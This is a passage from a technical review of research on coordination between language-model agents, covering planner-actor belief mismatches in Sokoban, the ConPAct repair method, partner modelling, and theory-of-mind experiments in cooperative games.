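Failed runs also give the agents more chances to disagree. Solving a Sokoban level ends the run, whereas a deadlocked team normally continues until it uses up its 60 model calls. If each handoff between two copies of Opus 5 had an independent 26.5% chance of mismatch, the chance of at least one mismatch in six handoffs would be 1 − 0.735⁶, or about 84%. The same calculation with the mismatch rate for two copies of Sol gives about 88% after four handoffs. Mismatches surely cluster around difficult scenes, so the real numbers will differ,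 but a figure near 85% could arise even if mismatches did not contribute to failure. Failure can also lead to mismatches, because a stuck actor hands control back, which adds another handoff.

The mismatch rate also does not predict success well across pairs. With text, Qwen3.6-27B had a mismatch rate of 48.4% both with another copy of itself and with the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, but the two copies succeeded in 63.6% of runs and the mixed pair in 21.7%.

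A fairer test would compare a pair's solved and unsolved runs of the same level, measuring mismatch per handoff up to the same point in each run. The data should already exist, since there were eight attempts per level.

The controlled experiments are better evidence. In the first, the researchers gave an actor one of 300 Sokoban scenes and a fixed sub-goal that was either feasible or blocked. They changed only what was added to its prompt: nothing, a form with random answers, a control text of similar length, or relevant facts about the board supplied by Opus 5. They then looked at the actor's next response.

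When the sub-goal was blocked, the right response was to hand control back to the planner. Sol did this 0.4% of the time without help and 94.5% of the time when given the facts. Random answers and the control text made no difference. The facts raised Terra's rate from 0% to 91.0%, but raised the small Qwen3-VL-8B's rate only from 5.0% to 29.2%.

When the sub-goal was feasible, the facts raised the share of useful first moves from 32.2% to 80.9% for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 39.2% to 90.2% for Terra. A form filled with random answers also raised Terra's share, to 58.7%, so part of its improvement may come from simply having a form in the prompt.

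This shows that mistaken beliefs about the environment cause wrong moves, but not that disagreement with the partner causes them, because the facts were mostly true and would presumably have helped an agent working alone.

In the second experiment, which covered whole runs, Li and colleagues inserted correct forms taken from the environment (the oracle condition). With Sol planning and Terra acting, mismatch fell from 61.9% to 7.3% and success rose from 47.2% to 84.1%. Forms from Opus 5, which can contain errors, raised success to 80.1%. When GPT-5.5 was the actor, the correct forms cut mismatch from 48.4% to 10.4% but raised success only from 67.8% to 72.2%.

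The size of the first gain is uncertain. The paper labels this experiment as Sokoban only, but its figures for runs without the oracle match those for Sokoban and MiniGrid combined. Elsewhere in the paper, Sol and Terra solve 75.1% of Sokoban runs without help. If the figures for runs with the oracle cover only Sokoban, success rose by about 9 percentage points, not 37.

The oracle made the agents agree more often, but it also made their forms far more accurate, with Terra's going from 24.1% to 90.5% correct. The study did not separate these two effects, which it could have done by giving both agents the same false facts so that they agreed without being accurate.

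### How ConPAct repairs a disagreement

The remedy, Consistent Plan-Act or ConPAct, uses the same comparison of forms to start a discussion. ConPAct-I, where the I stands for inference, works on existing models without training:

1. A program compares the planner's and actor's forms for the same scene. If they match, the run continues.
2. If they differ, the program pauses the environment and sends both agents the disputed fields with both answers. It doesn't say which is right.
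3. The actor looks at the scene again and replies with a revised form and a proposed action. The planner then responds with its own form and either keeps or changes the sub-goal.
4. The program compares the new forms. The agents get up to three rounds and stop as soon as every field matches.
5. The run resumes with the actor's last reply, whether or not the two have agreed.

Comparing the agents' accounts of the environment is mechanical. In one case, the planner said that a box was directly above the player. The actor reported empty floor above and a wall to the right, and wanted to move up for a better view, which would have pushed the box against the upper wall. After receiving the two contradictions, the actor looked again, saw the box, and withdrew the move. It then went left and up, which put it beside the box as the planner intended. In the run without the intervention, it pushed the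 box against the wall.

Li and colleagues compared ConPAct-I with an ordinary planner-actor pair and with the planner's model working alone. The table gives success rates.

| Planner → actor | Sokoban: ordinary pair | Sokoban: ConPAct-I | Sokoban: planner alone | MiniGrid: ordinary pair | MiniGrid: ConPAct-I | MiniGrid: planner alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 → Sonnet 5 | 84.2% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 33.1% | 36.7% | 60.0% |
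| Sol → Terra | 75.1% | 86.6% | 83.8% | 38.6% | 54.4% | 54.5% |
| Kimi K3 → Kimi K2.6 | 57.7% | 65.8% | 68.9% | 28.3% | 34.2% | 42.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B → Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 15.7% | 22.6% | 13.9% | 13.5% | 22.8% |

ConPAct-I beat the ordinary pair in every comparison here except the one with the weakest pair on MiniGrid. But across these games and two others, Crafter and Procgen, the planner's model alone equalled or beat ConPAct-I in 15 of 16 comparisons. It also averaged about 14 model calls per run, compared with 33 for ConPAct-I. For these games, a developer with access to the stronger model would need some other reason to add a weaker partner.

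The case for two agents is stronger when both are equally capable. Two copies of Sol with ConPAct-I solved 92.1% of Sokoban runs, compared with 83.8% for one copy alone and 79.4% for an ordinary pair. On MiniGrid the figures were 62.6%, 54.5% and 53.1%. On OSWorld, a set of 361 desktop computer tasks, ConPAct-I gained at most one percentage point over the better of the single agent and the ordinary pair.

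The extra discussion raised the number of calls per action by about a third, from 1.06 to 1.43. Total calls per run fell slightly, from 35.4 to 33.0, because the agents took fewer actions. They wrote more text, about 7,200 tokens per run, up from 5,300, although the ConPAct-I figure covers only 83% of runs.

### What does the work in ConPAct

The researchers also removed parts of the method. These are the results for Sol and Terra on Sokoban:

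| Version | Disagreements repaired | Mismatch remaining | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0% | 57.3% | 75.1% |
| General request to review, disputed fields not named | 90.8% | 5.3% | 83.2% |
| Disputed fields named, only the actor may revise | 37.7% | 36.5% | 83.4% |
| Full ConPAct-I | 98.0% | 1.2% | 86.6% |

Li and colleagues conclude that both agents should take part and that the feedback should specify the conflict. The full version performed best, but the two middle versions succeeded equally often, even though one left about seven times as much mismatch as the other. The same pattern appears on MiniGrid.

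Another control supports the same conclusion. Instead of starting a discussion, the program discarded conflicting replies and asked both agents again, up to three times, until their forms happened to match. Sol and Terra succeeded 74.9% of the time, no better than without correction. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from making the agents look at the board again with some reason to doubt their first reading.

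A second look at the moves doesn't fully explain ConPAct-I's result, though. A single copy of Sol that criticized and revised its own moves reached 86.5% on Sokoban, compared with 92.1% for two copies with ConPAct-I.

### Training agents to agree

Two other variants train Qwen3-VL, an open-weight family of image-reading models, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the teacher. ConPAct-S (S for sampling) has Sol play both roles under ConPAct-I and keeps the stretches of each run that end in full agreement, even if the run later failed. The student model is trained to produce only the replies that contain no contradiction. Earlier mistaken replies stay in its context so it can learn to correct errors without learning to make them.

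ConPAct-R (R for replaying) starts from recordings of one agent playing alone. Sol rewrites each recording as a conversation between a planner and an actor, without changing the moves. Around poor moves, it adds an invented misreading or bad sub-goal, followed by a correction. At test time, neither variant uses a program to compare the forms, so the actor itself has to ask for a discussion.

With the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL in both roles, ConPAct-S solved 39.7% of MiniGrid runs and ConPAct-R solved 33.9%. The best competing training method reached 29.1%, and ordinary planner-actor training reached 15.8%. On Sokoban, the lead was small, at 68.4% and 66.9% against 66.2% for the best competitor. On Procgen, the 8-billion-parameter version of ConPAct-S did worse than a single agent trained on ordinary demonstrations. Each setting had only one training run, so small differences may be noise.

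Much of the improvement arose before the agents discussed anything. On Sokoban, the 32B planner's first form was correct 49.3% of the time after training on ordinary planner-actor data and 93.7% of the time after ConPAct-R. The corresponding rate for the actor rose from 50.3% to 94.1%. Initial mismatch fell from 35.4% to 10.5%, as expected when both agents read the board better.

Discussion was less reliable. On Sokoban, the trained 32B actor asked for a discussion in 71.6% of disagreements, and 13.3% of the disagreements it raised remained unresolved. On MiniGrid, it asked about as often, but 64.7% of those it raised remained unresolved. The training method therefore works at least partly by teaching a model to perceive the board correctly, which would also help an agent with no partner.

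### When both agents agree on something false

Comparing forms can't detect an error that both agents share, and such errors are common even between copies of a strong model. In the image condition, two copies of Sol agreed at 58.4% of handoffs, but the actor's form was correct at only 45.4%. They therefore agreed on a false description of the board at roughly 13% of handoffs or more, and ConPAct-I would have let the run continue in those cases.

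Discussion can also turn a disagreement into a shared error, because a mistaken agent may persuade one that was right. For the trained models, Li and colleagues checked both forms against the board before and after discussion. On Sokoban, with the 32B model in both roles, mismatch fell by 6.1 points after discussion, while correct agreement rose by 4.8 points and false agreement by 1.3. On MiniGrid, with a 32B planner and an 8B actor, mismatch fell by 11.5 points, while correct agreement rose by 7.5 and false agreement by 4.0.

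Across the six combinations of models and games, between a fifth and just over a third of the net gain in agreement was agreement on something false. When the researchers left corrective replies out of the training targets, the share rose to about half, so those discussions were about as likely to settle on a falsehood as on the truth. The researchers don't report this share for the GPT pairs under ConPAct-I, which repaired 96% to 99% of their disagreements. A repair rate near 100% could therefore include a fair number of shared errors.

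Disagreement is still useful for detecting errors. If two forms differ, at least one is wrong, and we can tell this without knowing the true state. But a falling mismatch rate is evidence of better understanding only if accuracy also rises.

### Written belief states

Agents can also make mistakes because they have forgotten part of their environment. *Theory of Mind for Multi-Agent Collaboration via Large Language Models* (Li, Chong and colleagues, 2023) gives an early example. Three agents had to find and defuse five bombs in five connected rooms. Each bomb required cuts in one to three colors in the correct order, and each agent carried cutters in only two colors. Each agent saw only the room it was in but could send messages to the other agents.

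GPT-4 agents invented facts about the bomb-defusal task. They searched for bombs the team had already defused, claimed to know the cutting sequence of a bomb nobody had inspected, or reasoned about bombs that didn't exist. An agent could also pass an invented fact to its partners in a message. The agents remembered only the rules and the previous two rounds, so anything older was lost unless an agent repeated it.

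The researchers asked each agent to keep a written belief state, a short text listing what it knew about the rooms, bombs and sequences. The agent updated this text after every observation, and the text stayed in its history and informed its next decision. For example, if an agent learned that bomb 1 needed a red cut, it replaced "unknown" with "red" and could still read this several rounds later.

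| Team | Invalid actions | Rounds needed | Score out of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 28.2% | 28.3 | 90 |
| GPT-4 with written beliefs | 13.9% | 12.3 | 90 |

Invalid actions fell by 50.7%, and the team finished in less than half as many rounds. The agents also answered 97.2% of questions about their own knowledge correctly, up from 80.0%. An optimal planner with access to all the information needed six rounds, fewer than the agents took. Li and colleagues ran only three trials per condition.

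The 50.7% figure concerns invalid actions, meaning those the rules forbade, such as walking to a room with no connecting hallway. It doesn't directly measure invented facts. Searching for a defused bomb, for example, was pointless but allowed, so it wasn't counted as invalid. The faster finish suggests that the agents also made fewer of these pointless moves, but the researchers didn't count them separately.

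Written beliefs preserve what an agent has seen but, unlike ConPAct, don't check what it is seeing now. If an agent misreads a bomb's sequence and writes it down, the mistake stays in the record. Written beliefs may also help models with longer memories less than they helped GPT-4, which had two rounds of history.

### Scoring actions before taking them

A program can check the action an agent proposes instead of its description of the scene. *CausalPlan* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2025) tests this in Overcooked, a cooking game in which two players share a kitchen and deliver onion soup. Language-model agents sometimes try to put an onion in the pot before picking one up. The paper calls such actions causally invalid because a step they depend on hasn't happened.

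CausalPlan first learns from recordings of a trained agent playing the game. It describes each moment with yes-or-no features, such as whether a player holds an onion or the soup is ready, and includes the agent's previous action. A neural network learns to predict the next action from these features. It also learns a number between 0 and 1 for each link between a feature and an action, meant as the probability that the feature influences the action. In a simplified diagram of one kitchen, the link from a pot with two onions to adding an onion is 0.9. The link from having just picked up an onion is 0.6 to adding it and 0 to filling a dish with soup.

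During play, the language model proposes several actions and gives each a probability *p*(*a*). CausalPlan adds up the links from every feature that is currently true to get a causal score *c*(*a*), then combines the two:

*f*(*a*) = γ *p*(*a*) + (1 − γ) *c*(*a*).

The setting γ determines how much weight the language model's own preference receives. The softmax function then turns the combined scores into probabilities, and the agent draws its action from them. If none of the proposed actions is legal, CausalPlan takes the legal action with the highest causal score.

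Suppose an agent has just picked up an onion and the pot holds two. Adding the onion gets a causal score of 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5. Filling a dish is impossible, so assume it scores 0. If the language model gives each action a probability of one half and γ is also one half, the combined scores are 1.0 and 0.25, and softmax gives adding the onion a probability of about 68% and filling a dish about 32%. CausalPlan has reduced the probability of the impossible action from 50%, but the agent would still try it about a third of the time.

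CausalPlan scores an action by adding links together rather than checking preconditions directly, so a strong link can make up for a missing requirement. For instance, finished soup adds 0.9 to the score for filling a dish even if the agent isn't holding a dish. The network also learns what the recorded agent tended to do next, so its links may reflect that agent's habits as well as what the kitchen allows. Nguyen and colleagues' proof that the method can recover the true causes assumes that the data contain every relevant cause and enough examples.

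The researchers tested CausalPlan with four open-weight models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, in five kitchens, alongside partners trained by reinforcement learning. They report fewer invalid actions and higher scores, with average gains of 29% for Qwen-14B and 22% for Llama-70B. With Llama-70B, CausalPlan outscored all five reinforcement-learning agents in three kitchens, came second in one and third in another. Its largest lead was 258.7 points to 185.3, or about 40%, although the paper's text puts it at 63%. Llama-70B also scored about 30% higher with CausalPlan than without it when partnered with programs trained to imitate human players.

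A test with Llama-8B in the simplest kitchen measured how much each part of CausalPlan adds. The agent averaged 121.3 points without CausalPlan, 141.3 with reweighted actions, and 150.7 when the backup action was also available. Each delivered soup is worth 20 points, so the full method added about one and a half soups per game.

CausalPlan includes the partner's visible state among its features, so it can learn to choose a different action when the partner already holds a full dish. But it doesn't model what the partner believes about the scene. It also relies on an accurate list of features from the game, whereas the Sokoban actor misread the board.

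## Wrong models of a partner's intentions

Two agents can agree on every fact about a scene and still collide, as A and B did when both went for the red box. To find such errors, a researcher needs to know what each agent expects its partner to do, and the simplest way to find out is to ask the agents.

### Asking agents what their partners intend

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CollabSim*, put language-model agents through four experiments that social scientists had designed for human teams:

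- In Shape Factory, agents make and trade shapes to fill orders.
- In DayTrader, they choose each round between investing for themselves and paying into a group fund whose higher returns everyone shares.
- In Hidden Profile, three agents pick the best candidate, and each knows facts that the others lack.
- In Map Task, a guide describes a route in words to a follower, who has to draw it.

After every action, the harness asks the agent how it sees the situation, what it thinks its partners are trying to do, and what it plans to do itself. In Hidden Profile and Map Task, the first question is instead what the team as a whole is trying to do. A small language model turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Chen and colleagues use these lists to measure how similar the agents' answers to the same question are, with identical answers scoring 1.

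| Task | Situation or team aim | Partner's intent | Own plan | Gap between first two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DayTrader | 0.893 | 0.889 | 0.902 | 0.004 |
| Shape Factory | 0.881 | 0.855 | 0.868 | 0.026 |
| Map Task | 0.840 | 0.787 | 0.764 | 0.053 |
| Hidden Profile | 0.912 | 0.856 | 0.889 | 0.056 |

Partner intent scored lowest in every task except Map Task, where the agents' own plans scored even lower. The gaps are small. DayTrader's is negligible, and Shape Factory's is about a third of the standard deviation of that task's overall scores across models and conditions. Only Map Task and Hidden Profile, where partners hold different private information, have gaps above 0.05.

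Chen and colleagues conclude that partner intent is a central source of difficulty. Their score can't establish this, because it compares answers about different agents. Suppose A is fetching the red box and B the blue one, and both know it. When asked what its partner is fetching, A answers "the blue box" and B answers "the red box". Both are right, but their answers differ. Now suppose both are heading for the red box, each expecting the other to take the blue one. Both answer "the blue box" and get a perfect score because their answers match, even though both are wrong and the misunderstanding will lose them a point.

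A better measure would compare A's answer about B with B's stated plan. CollabSim records both, so someone could compute it from the existing logs.

High agreement also doesn't mean that a team is doing well, because agents can understand each other and still choose not to cooperate. In DayTrader, agents' answers became more alike as groups grew, and Chen and colleagues found from the logs that the agents were converging on private investment to avoid being exploited.

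### Two agents that each expect the other to switch

*Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of interpreting answers by building agents with a known model of their partner. Each agent has an order of theory of mind, meaning the number of levels in its reasoning about its partner. An order-0 agent treats its partner as part of the environment. An order-1 agent assumes its partner has order 0, and an order-2 agent assumes its partner has order 1.

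The simplest test is a game of 15 rounds. In each round, two agents choose between two options, here called red and blue, without communicating. Each gets five points if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same option. Each agent sees only what its partner chose in the previous round, and every game starts from a round in which both chose the same option, say red.

| Order | What the agent expects its partner to do | What it does |
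|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing new, so it responds to the partner's last choice, red | Switches to blue |
| 1 | The partner will switch to blue | Stays with red |
| 2 | The partner will stay with red | Switches to blue |

Two order-1 agents stayed with red, because each expected the other to switch. The next round started from the same position, so they made the same prediction and failed again, scoring zero over the whole game. Two order-0 agents also scored zero, because they switched together, first to blue and then back to red. An order-0 agent with an order-1 partner got all 75 points, because one switched and the other stayed.

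Mu and colleagues conclude that agents coordinate best when their orders differ by exactly one. Their results fit this, but the game allows only two ways to behave after a collision, and an order-2 agent acts exactly like an order-0 agent. The results therefore can't separate the effect of an agent's reasoning depth from the effect of its order being odd or even.

The pattern held in more complex tasks. All agents ran Llama-3.3-70B, and each pairing played 30 times. In a grid where two agents had to reach their goals without blocking each other, pairs whose orders differed by one took about 6 steps, while other pairs averaged 23 to 30, with 30 counting as failure. In a narrower grid, pairs one order apart took 7 to 8 steps and the others about 30. In a symmetrical Overcooked kitchen, pairs one order apart took 44 to 51 steps and the others 84 to 100, with 100 counting as failure.

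### Learning how a partner reasons

An agent that doesn't know its partner's order can try to work it out. The adaptive agent in the same study simulates three versions of its partner, with orders 0, 1 and 2, and gives each a weight that starts at 1. Before each move, it does the following:

1. Each simulated partner predicts what the real partner will do.
2. The agent picks one simulation at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and chooses the best response to that prediction.
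3. It observes the partner's actual move and reduces the weight of every simulation that was wrong.

The reduction follows a standard learning method called Hedge:

*w*ₖ ← *w*ₖ · e^(−ηℓₖ),

where *w*ₖ is the weight of the order-*k* simulation, ℓₖ is 1 if its prediction was wrong and 0 if it was right, and η sets the speed of learning. Mu and colleagues set η to 1, so each mistake multiplies a weight by about 0.37.

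Suppose both agents have just chosen red, and the real partner, which has order 1, stays with red. The order-1 simulation predicted this, while the other two predicted blue. The weights become 0.37, 1 and 0.37, so the probability of using the order-1 simulation rises from 33% to 58%, and then to 79% after another failure.

Once the two agents coordinate, all three simulations correctly predict that the partner will repeat its choice, so the weights stop changing. The agent therefore learns only from failures, which makes its average score easy to calculate. With an order-1 partner, the agent should fail about once per game and score 69.9. With an order-0 or order-2 partner, two of the three simulations are right from the start, so the expected score is 73.1. The measured scores in the table, where the adaptive agent is the first player, are very close to these values.

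| Partner | Points in the two-option game | Steps, open grid | Steps, narrow grid | Steps, Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 0 | 72.8 | 6.0 | 8.1 | 47.5 |
| Order 1 | 70.0 | 7.9 | 10.1 | 57.6 |
| Order 2 | 73.0 | 6.3 | 8.2 | 46.0 |
| Another adaptive agent | 68.2 | 7.6 | 8.6 | 50.5 |

The randomness in step 2 matters when both agents adapt. A version that always used the simulation with the fewest mistakes did slightly better with most fixed partners, but two copies of it scored zero in the two-option game. The copies corrected their views of each other at the same time and in the same way, so they kept colliding. Random choices let one copy switch options while the other stays.

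Mu and colleagues also tested when matching orders matters less. They added a third option to the game, so that two choices would coordinate with any move by the partner, and raised the model's temperature, which makes its output more random. Some mismatched pairs then did better than matched ones. Orders 0 and 2 averaged 64 points, while orders 1 and 2 averaged 47, slightly below the 50 expected from two agents choosing at random. Because the researchers made both changes at once, we can't tell which was responsible.

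### Interrupting a plan when the partner changes course

An agent in the two-option game reconsiders every round, but agents in longer tasks commit to a plan for many steps. A good prediction about a partner is useless if the agent doesn't act on it until the plan is finished. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula et al., 2026) studies this problem in a burrito kitchen based on Overcooked. A language model chooses among 27 skills, such as washing a plate or chopping meat, and an ordinary program carries out the chosen skill step by step. The partner sends no messages, so the agent has to infer the partner's current skill from its movements.

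A separate program makes this inference with Bayes' rule. Its starting probabilities depend on how often the partner has completed each skill. It then multiplies the probability of each skill by the probability that a partner using that skill would make the observed moves, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The agent doesn't know how its partner turns skills into movements, so it assumes the partner moves as the agent itself would.

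For example, suppose the program considers it 70% likely that the partner is chopping and 30% likely that it is washing plates. The partner then takes a step towards the sink. This step has a probability of 0.02 if the partner is chopping and 0.6 if it is washing. The updated probability of chopping is

0.7 × 0.02 / (0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.6) ≈ 0.07,

so washing is now 93% likely.

Before making this update, the program checks whether the new evidence contradicts its previous best guess. Here it does, because 0.02 is below the threshold of 0.04. The check has to come first because, after the update, the best guess would be washing and a step towards the sink would no longer be surprising.

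A contradiction interrupts the agent's current skill only if the previous guess had a probability of at least 0.65 and had been stable for three updates, and at least six steps have passed since the last interruption. The language model then receives the new probabilities and chooses again.

Goel and colleagues tested the agent with 12 partners trained by reinforcement learning to prefer particular jobs. The table gives average rewards with GPT-4o as the planner. ProAgent is an earlier language-model agent that predicts its partner's intentions but doesn't interrupt a skill when those intentions change. The TALENTS agent was trained by reinforcement learning in this kitchen.

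| Kitchen and partners' preferred jobs | Full method | Interruptions only | Beliefs in prompt only | Neither | ProAgent | TALENTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, plating and washing | 1,533 | 1,405 | 1,190 | 1,080 | 732 | 1,212 |
| Open, cooking | 337 | 305 | 263 | 274 | 388 | 398 |
| Open, fetching ingredients | 1,420 | 1,325 | 1,110 | 1,015 | 549 | 1,101 |
| Ring, plating and washing | 663 | 610 | 566 | 212 | 313 | 1,019 |
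| Ring, cooking | 231 | 225 | 264 | 215 | 161 | 935 |
| Ring, fetching ingredients | 506 | 475 | 439 | 607 | 271 | 1,237 |

In the open kitchen, the full method scored far higher than ProAgent when paired with two groups of partners, but partner modelling explains only part of the lead. With partners that preferred plating and washing, the version without partner tracking beat ProAgent by 348 points, and tracking and interruptions together added 453 more. In a third kitchen, where neither player could cook alone, all the language-model agents scored below 50.

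Interruptions generally helped more than describing the partner's likely skill in the prompt. In the open kitchen, the new agent's guesses about the partner were correct 79% of the time and ProAgent's 78%, but the new agent acted on its correct guesses more often. Goel and colleagues define the belief-action gap as the share of decisions in which the agent has correctly identified the partner's skill but chooses or continues a skill that doesn't complement it. People decided beforehand which skills complemented each other. The gap was 41% for ProAgent and 20% for the new agent in the open kitchen, and 38% and 28% in the ring.

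The new agent interrupted itself only about twice in an episode of 2,400 steps with the plating and washing partners. A version that considered replanning every ten steps did so 43 times and earned about the same, 1,490 points. With the cooking partners in the open kitchen, the periodic version earned more, 515 points to 337. The advantage of selective interruption is therefore mainly that it needs fewer calls to the language model. Two interruptions also seem unlikely to add more than 300 points, the difference between the full method and beliefs in the prompt alone. Rewards varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations above 400 in both versions, so the true effect may be smaller.

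### Describing the partner in words

A language model can also keep track of its partner by writing down its guess at the partner's goal. *Your Co-Workers Matter* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested an early version of this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Two agents built a structure from coloured blocks. Each had information only about its own part of the design and its own supply of blocks, so an agent might need its partner's yellow blocks or have to wait for its partner to build the base.

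Before each action, the agent recorded its partner's long-term goal, immediate plan and supply of blocks, entering "unknown" where it had no information. The unknown entries could prompt it to ask for the missing information. The agent then reviewed its past actions, with help from a program that compared the structure with its goal.

These two additions raised the rate of completed tasks by 30 percentage points. The program that checked for building errors would also help an agent working alone, so this figure doesn't isolate the effect of partner modelling. Wu and colleagues also tested partner modelling without the review step, and report that it improved results when the agents depended on each other.

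Their analysis of 73 failures is also useful because the models could handle the blocks well enough when working alone. In the hardest tasks, 55.6% of errors came from agents that helped their partner and neglected their own part of the structure. A partner who expected them to build that part would have been wrong. Another 25.0% of errors came from agents that didn't ask for information they needed.

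### CoBel-World and the decision to send a message

*Collaborative Belief Reasoning with LLMs for Efficient Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents CoBel-World, a method in which an agent uses a model of its partner to decide when to talk. The agent stores beliefs in a fixed format. If Alice sees an apple in the bedroom, she records that she believes it is there. If Bob tells her about the apple, she records that *Bob* believes it is there. This lets her track which facts Bob already has.

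At the start, the agents propose and revise a shared set of rules about the task and what each of them can do. They then repeat these steps:

1. The language model updates the agent's beliefs about the environment from what it sees and hears, and its beliefs about the partner from the partner's messages.
2. It predicts how the environment may change and makes a plan.
3. It predicts what the partner will believe and do.
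4. It looks for facts that only one of them knows and for plans that conflict, such as both searching the same room.
5. If it finds a problem, it sends a message with the missing facts and its own intention. Otherwise, it acts without sending one.

In the updates that Wang and colleagues describe as Bayesian in style, the language model writes down what seems likely without calculating probabilities. An invented fact can therefore enter the record and affect later plans, as the researchers observed in some failed runs.

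Researchers compared CoBel-World with two other methods for language-model agents. CoELA generates a message before each plan, and CaPo starts a multi-round discussion when certain events occur. In the first benchmark, two agents had to carry objects through a simulated house within a time limit.

| Model | Objects delivered: CoBel-World | CoELA | CaPo | Message tokens: CoBel-World | CoELA | Saving over CoELA |
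|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 84.6% | 77.2% | 64.6% | 1,475 | 3,735 | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.7% | 62.9% | 57.1% | 641 | 3,000 | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 80.7% | 79.4% | 901 | 2,512 | 64% |

In the second benchmark, which consisted of household chores, CoBel-World with GPT-4o needed 71 steps when the agents had to look for objects by sight, compared with 99 for the other two methods. Across both benchmarks, CoBel-World used about 60% to 84% fewer message tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word) than CoELA, a slightly wider range than the 64–79% that Wang and colleagues give in their summary.

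These savings cover only the text that agents send each other. CoBel-World also uses the language model to update beliefs and predict the partner's plans, and the figures leave out the text generated in those steps. They therefore don't show whether the method saves computation.

Two agents that followed hand-written rules and sent no messages delivered 75.8% of the objects, a higher share than CoELA or CaPo delivered with DeepSeek-V3.2.

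When Wang and colleagues removed belief updating and prediction, agents using GPT-4o took an average of 68 steps on the chores, up from 52. Writing the beliefs in ordinary sentences instead of the fixed format raised the average only to 55. The content of the beliefs seems to matter more than their format, although the removed components covered the environment as well as the partner. CoBel-World also helped when only one agent used it. In the house, two CoELA agents delivered 63% of the objects, a mixed pair 73%, and two CoBel-World agents 80%.

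### Spotting a misunderstanding from outside

If agents don't notice that they misunderstand each other, a separate model could in principle monitor their conversation and warn them. *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind* (Kowalyshyn and Scheutz, 2025) tested a necessary part of this ability on conversations between humans. One person, the searcher, walked through rooms looking for coloured boxes. The other, the director, had an incomplete map and gave instructions by voice.

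For each of 1,142 utterances in six conversations, a language model recorded the beliefs, goals and commitments of both speakers. Two people did the same from the transcripts. Two people also produced a reference record with the help of video from the searcher's head-mounted camera. A language model then acted as judge and compared each transcript-based record with the reference, looking for four types of discrepancy:

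- A belief contradiction occurs when the two speakers hold opposing beliefs, for instance about which room contains the green box.
- An omission is an update missing from the transcript-based record.
- An unsupported belief is an entry that the reference neither confirms nor contradicts.
- A false belief is an entry that the reference shows to be wrong, such as a green box where there is a pink one.

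The totals over all six conversations are as follows:

| Author of the record | Contradictions | Omissions | Unsupported beliefs | False beliefs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 181 | 394 | 645 | 18 | 1,238 |
| Gemma 8.5B | 813 | 1 | 446 | 5 | 1,265 |
| Humans with transcript only | 958 | 383 | 233 | 3 | 1,577 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 931 | 930 | 1,510 | 25 | 3,396 |

Each model judged its own record, while Claude judged the human one, so the apparent advantage of two of the models over the humans may reflect the difference in judges. When Kowalyshyn and Scheutz checked the findings for the first conversation, they agreed with 88% of o3-mini's, 79% of Gemma's and 73% of Claude's findings about their own records, but with only 52% of Claude's findings about the human record.

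Counting only the confirmed findings reverses the ranking for that conversation, with 98 discrepancies for the humans, 147 for Gemma, 155 for o3-mini and 383 for Claude. The comparison is still rough because the check didn't cover discrepancies that the judges had missed. The clearest difference is that the humans had the fewest unsupported beliefs. People who can't see the rooms also make many mistakes, but they add fewer details that nobody mentioned.

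The results don't measure how well a model would detect a misunderstanding between partners. If the searcher and director really disagreed about the green box, a correct record would contain opposing beliefs, which would be a discrepancy under the definition above. A direct test would use conversations in which the partners are known to misunderstand each other at certain points, and measure how many of these points a model finds and how often it raises a false alarm.

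### Whether stated beliefs drive actions

The kitchen experiments give some reason to doubt that an agent's account of its partner helps predict the agent's next action, as most of these methods assume. When Goel and colleagues put the partner's likely skill in the prompt, the reward in the open kitchen with plating and washing partners rose from 1,080 to 1,190. When they used the same estimate to interrupt the agent, without showing it to the language model, the reward rose to 1,405. A correct description of the partner in the prompt can have little effect on a model's choice, at least if nothing makes the model reconsider a plan it has already started.

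The two-option game shows that this weakness can be avoided. In that game, the harness first obtains a prediction of the partner's move and then prompts the model to respond to it. Scores close to the theoretical values suggest that the model responded to the prediction almost every time. The decision was also very simple, so this result may not hold in a kitchen with 27 skills.

CollabSim's questions come after the agent has acted, so the agent may give a sensible explanation for a move it made for another reason. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that such self-reports may differ from the actual decision process, and they consider differences between reports and behaviour worth studying. Their example is DayTrader with nine agents, where the agents' confidence in their shared understanding tended to rise while cooperation fell. The reports could still be accurate, because an agent can understand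 its partners perfectly and prefer to keep its money.

Questioning an agent can also change what it does. In the Sokoban experiments described earlier, adding a randomly filled-in form to the prompt increased one actor's share of useful moves. An experimenter can reduce this risk by questioning a copy of the agent and deleting the answers before the run continues.

The best test is to change the belief and see whether the action changes too. For instance, an experimenter could tell A, before it sets off, that B is going for the red box. If A changes both its answer and its route, the belief probably affects the route, although A might instead be following a hint in the message.

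### Whether deeper reasoning about a partner helps

More reasoning about a partner helps when it corrects a wrong expectation, but it can also create one. In the two-option game, replacing an order-0 agent with an order-1 agent turns failure into success if the partner has order 0, but success into failure if the partner has order 1.

In Overcooked, order-1 agents finished in an average of 56 steps across a mix of partners, compared with 60 for order-2 agents and 65 for order-0 agents. Reasoning about the partner helped, but a second level of reasoning didn't improve on the first. The adaptive agents took 48 or 49 steps, about the same as a conventional agent trained by reinforcement learning. Mu and colleagues found that the conventional agent showed no real theory of mind.

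Prompts that encourage agents to think about their partners have mixed effects too. Chen and colleagues gave some agents instructions based on theories of human collaboration, such as to track what teammates know and check for shared understanding. In DayTrader with six agents, these instructions raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's cooperation rate from 1% to 84% and quadrupled its average wealth. Llama-4's cooperation rate fell from 64% to 15%.

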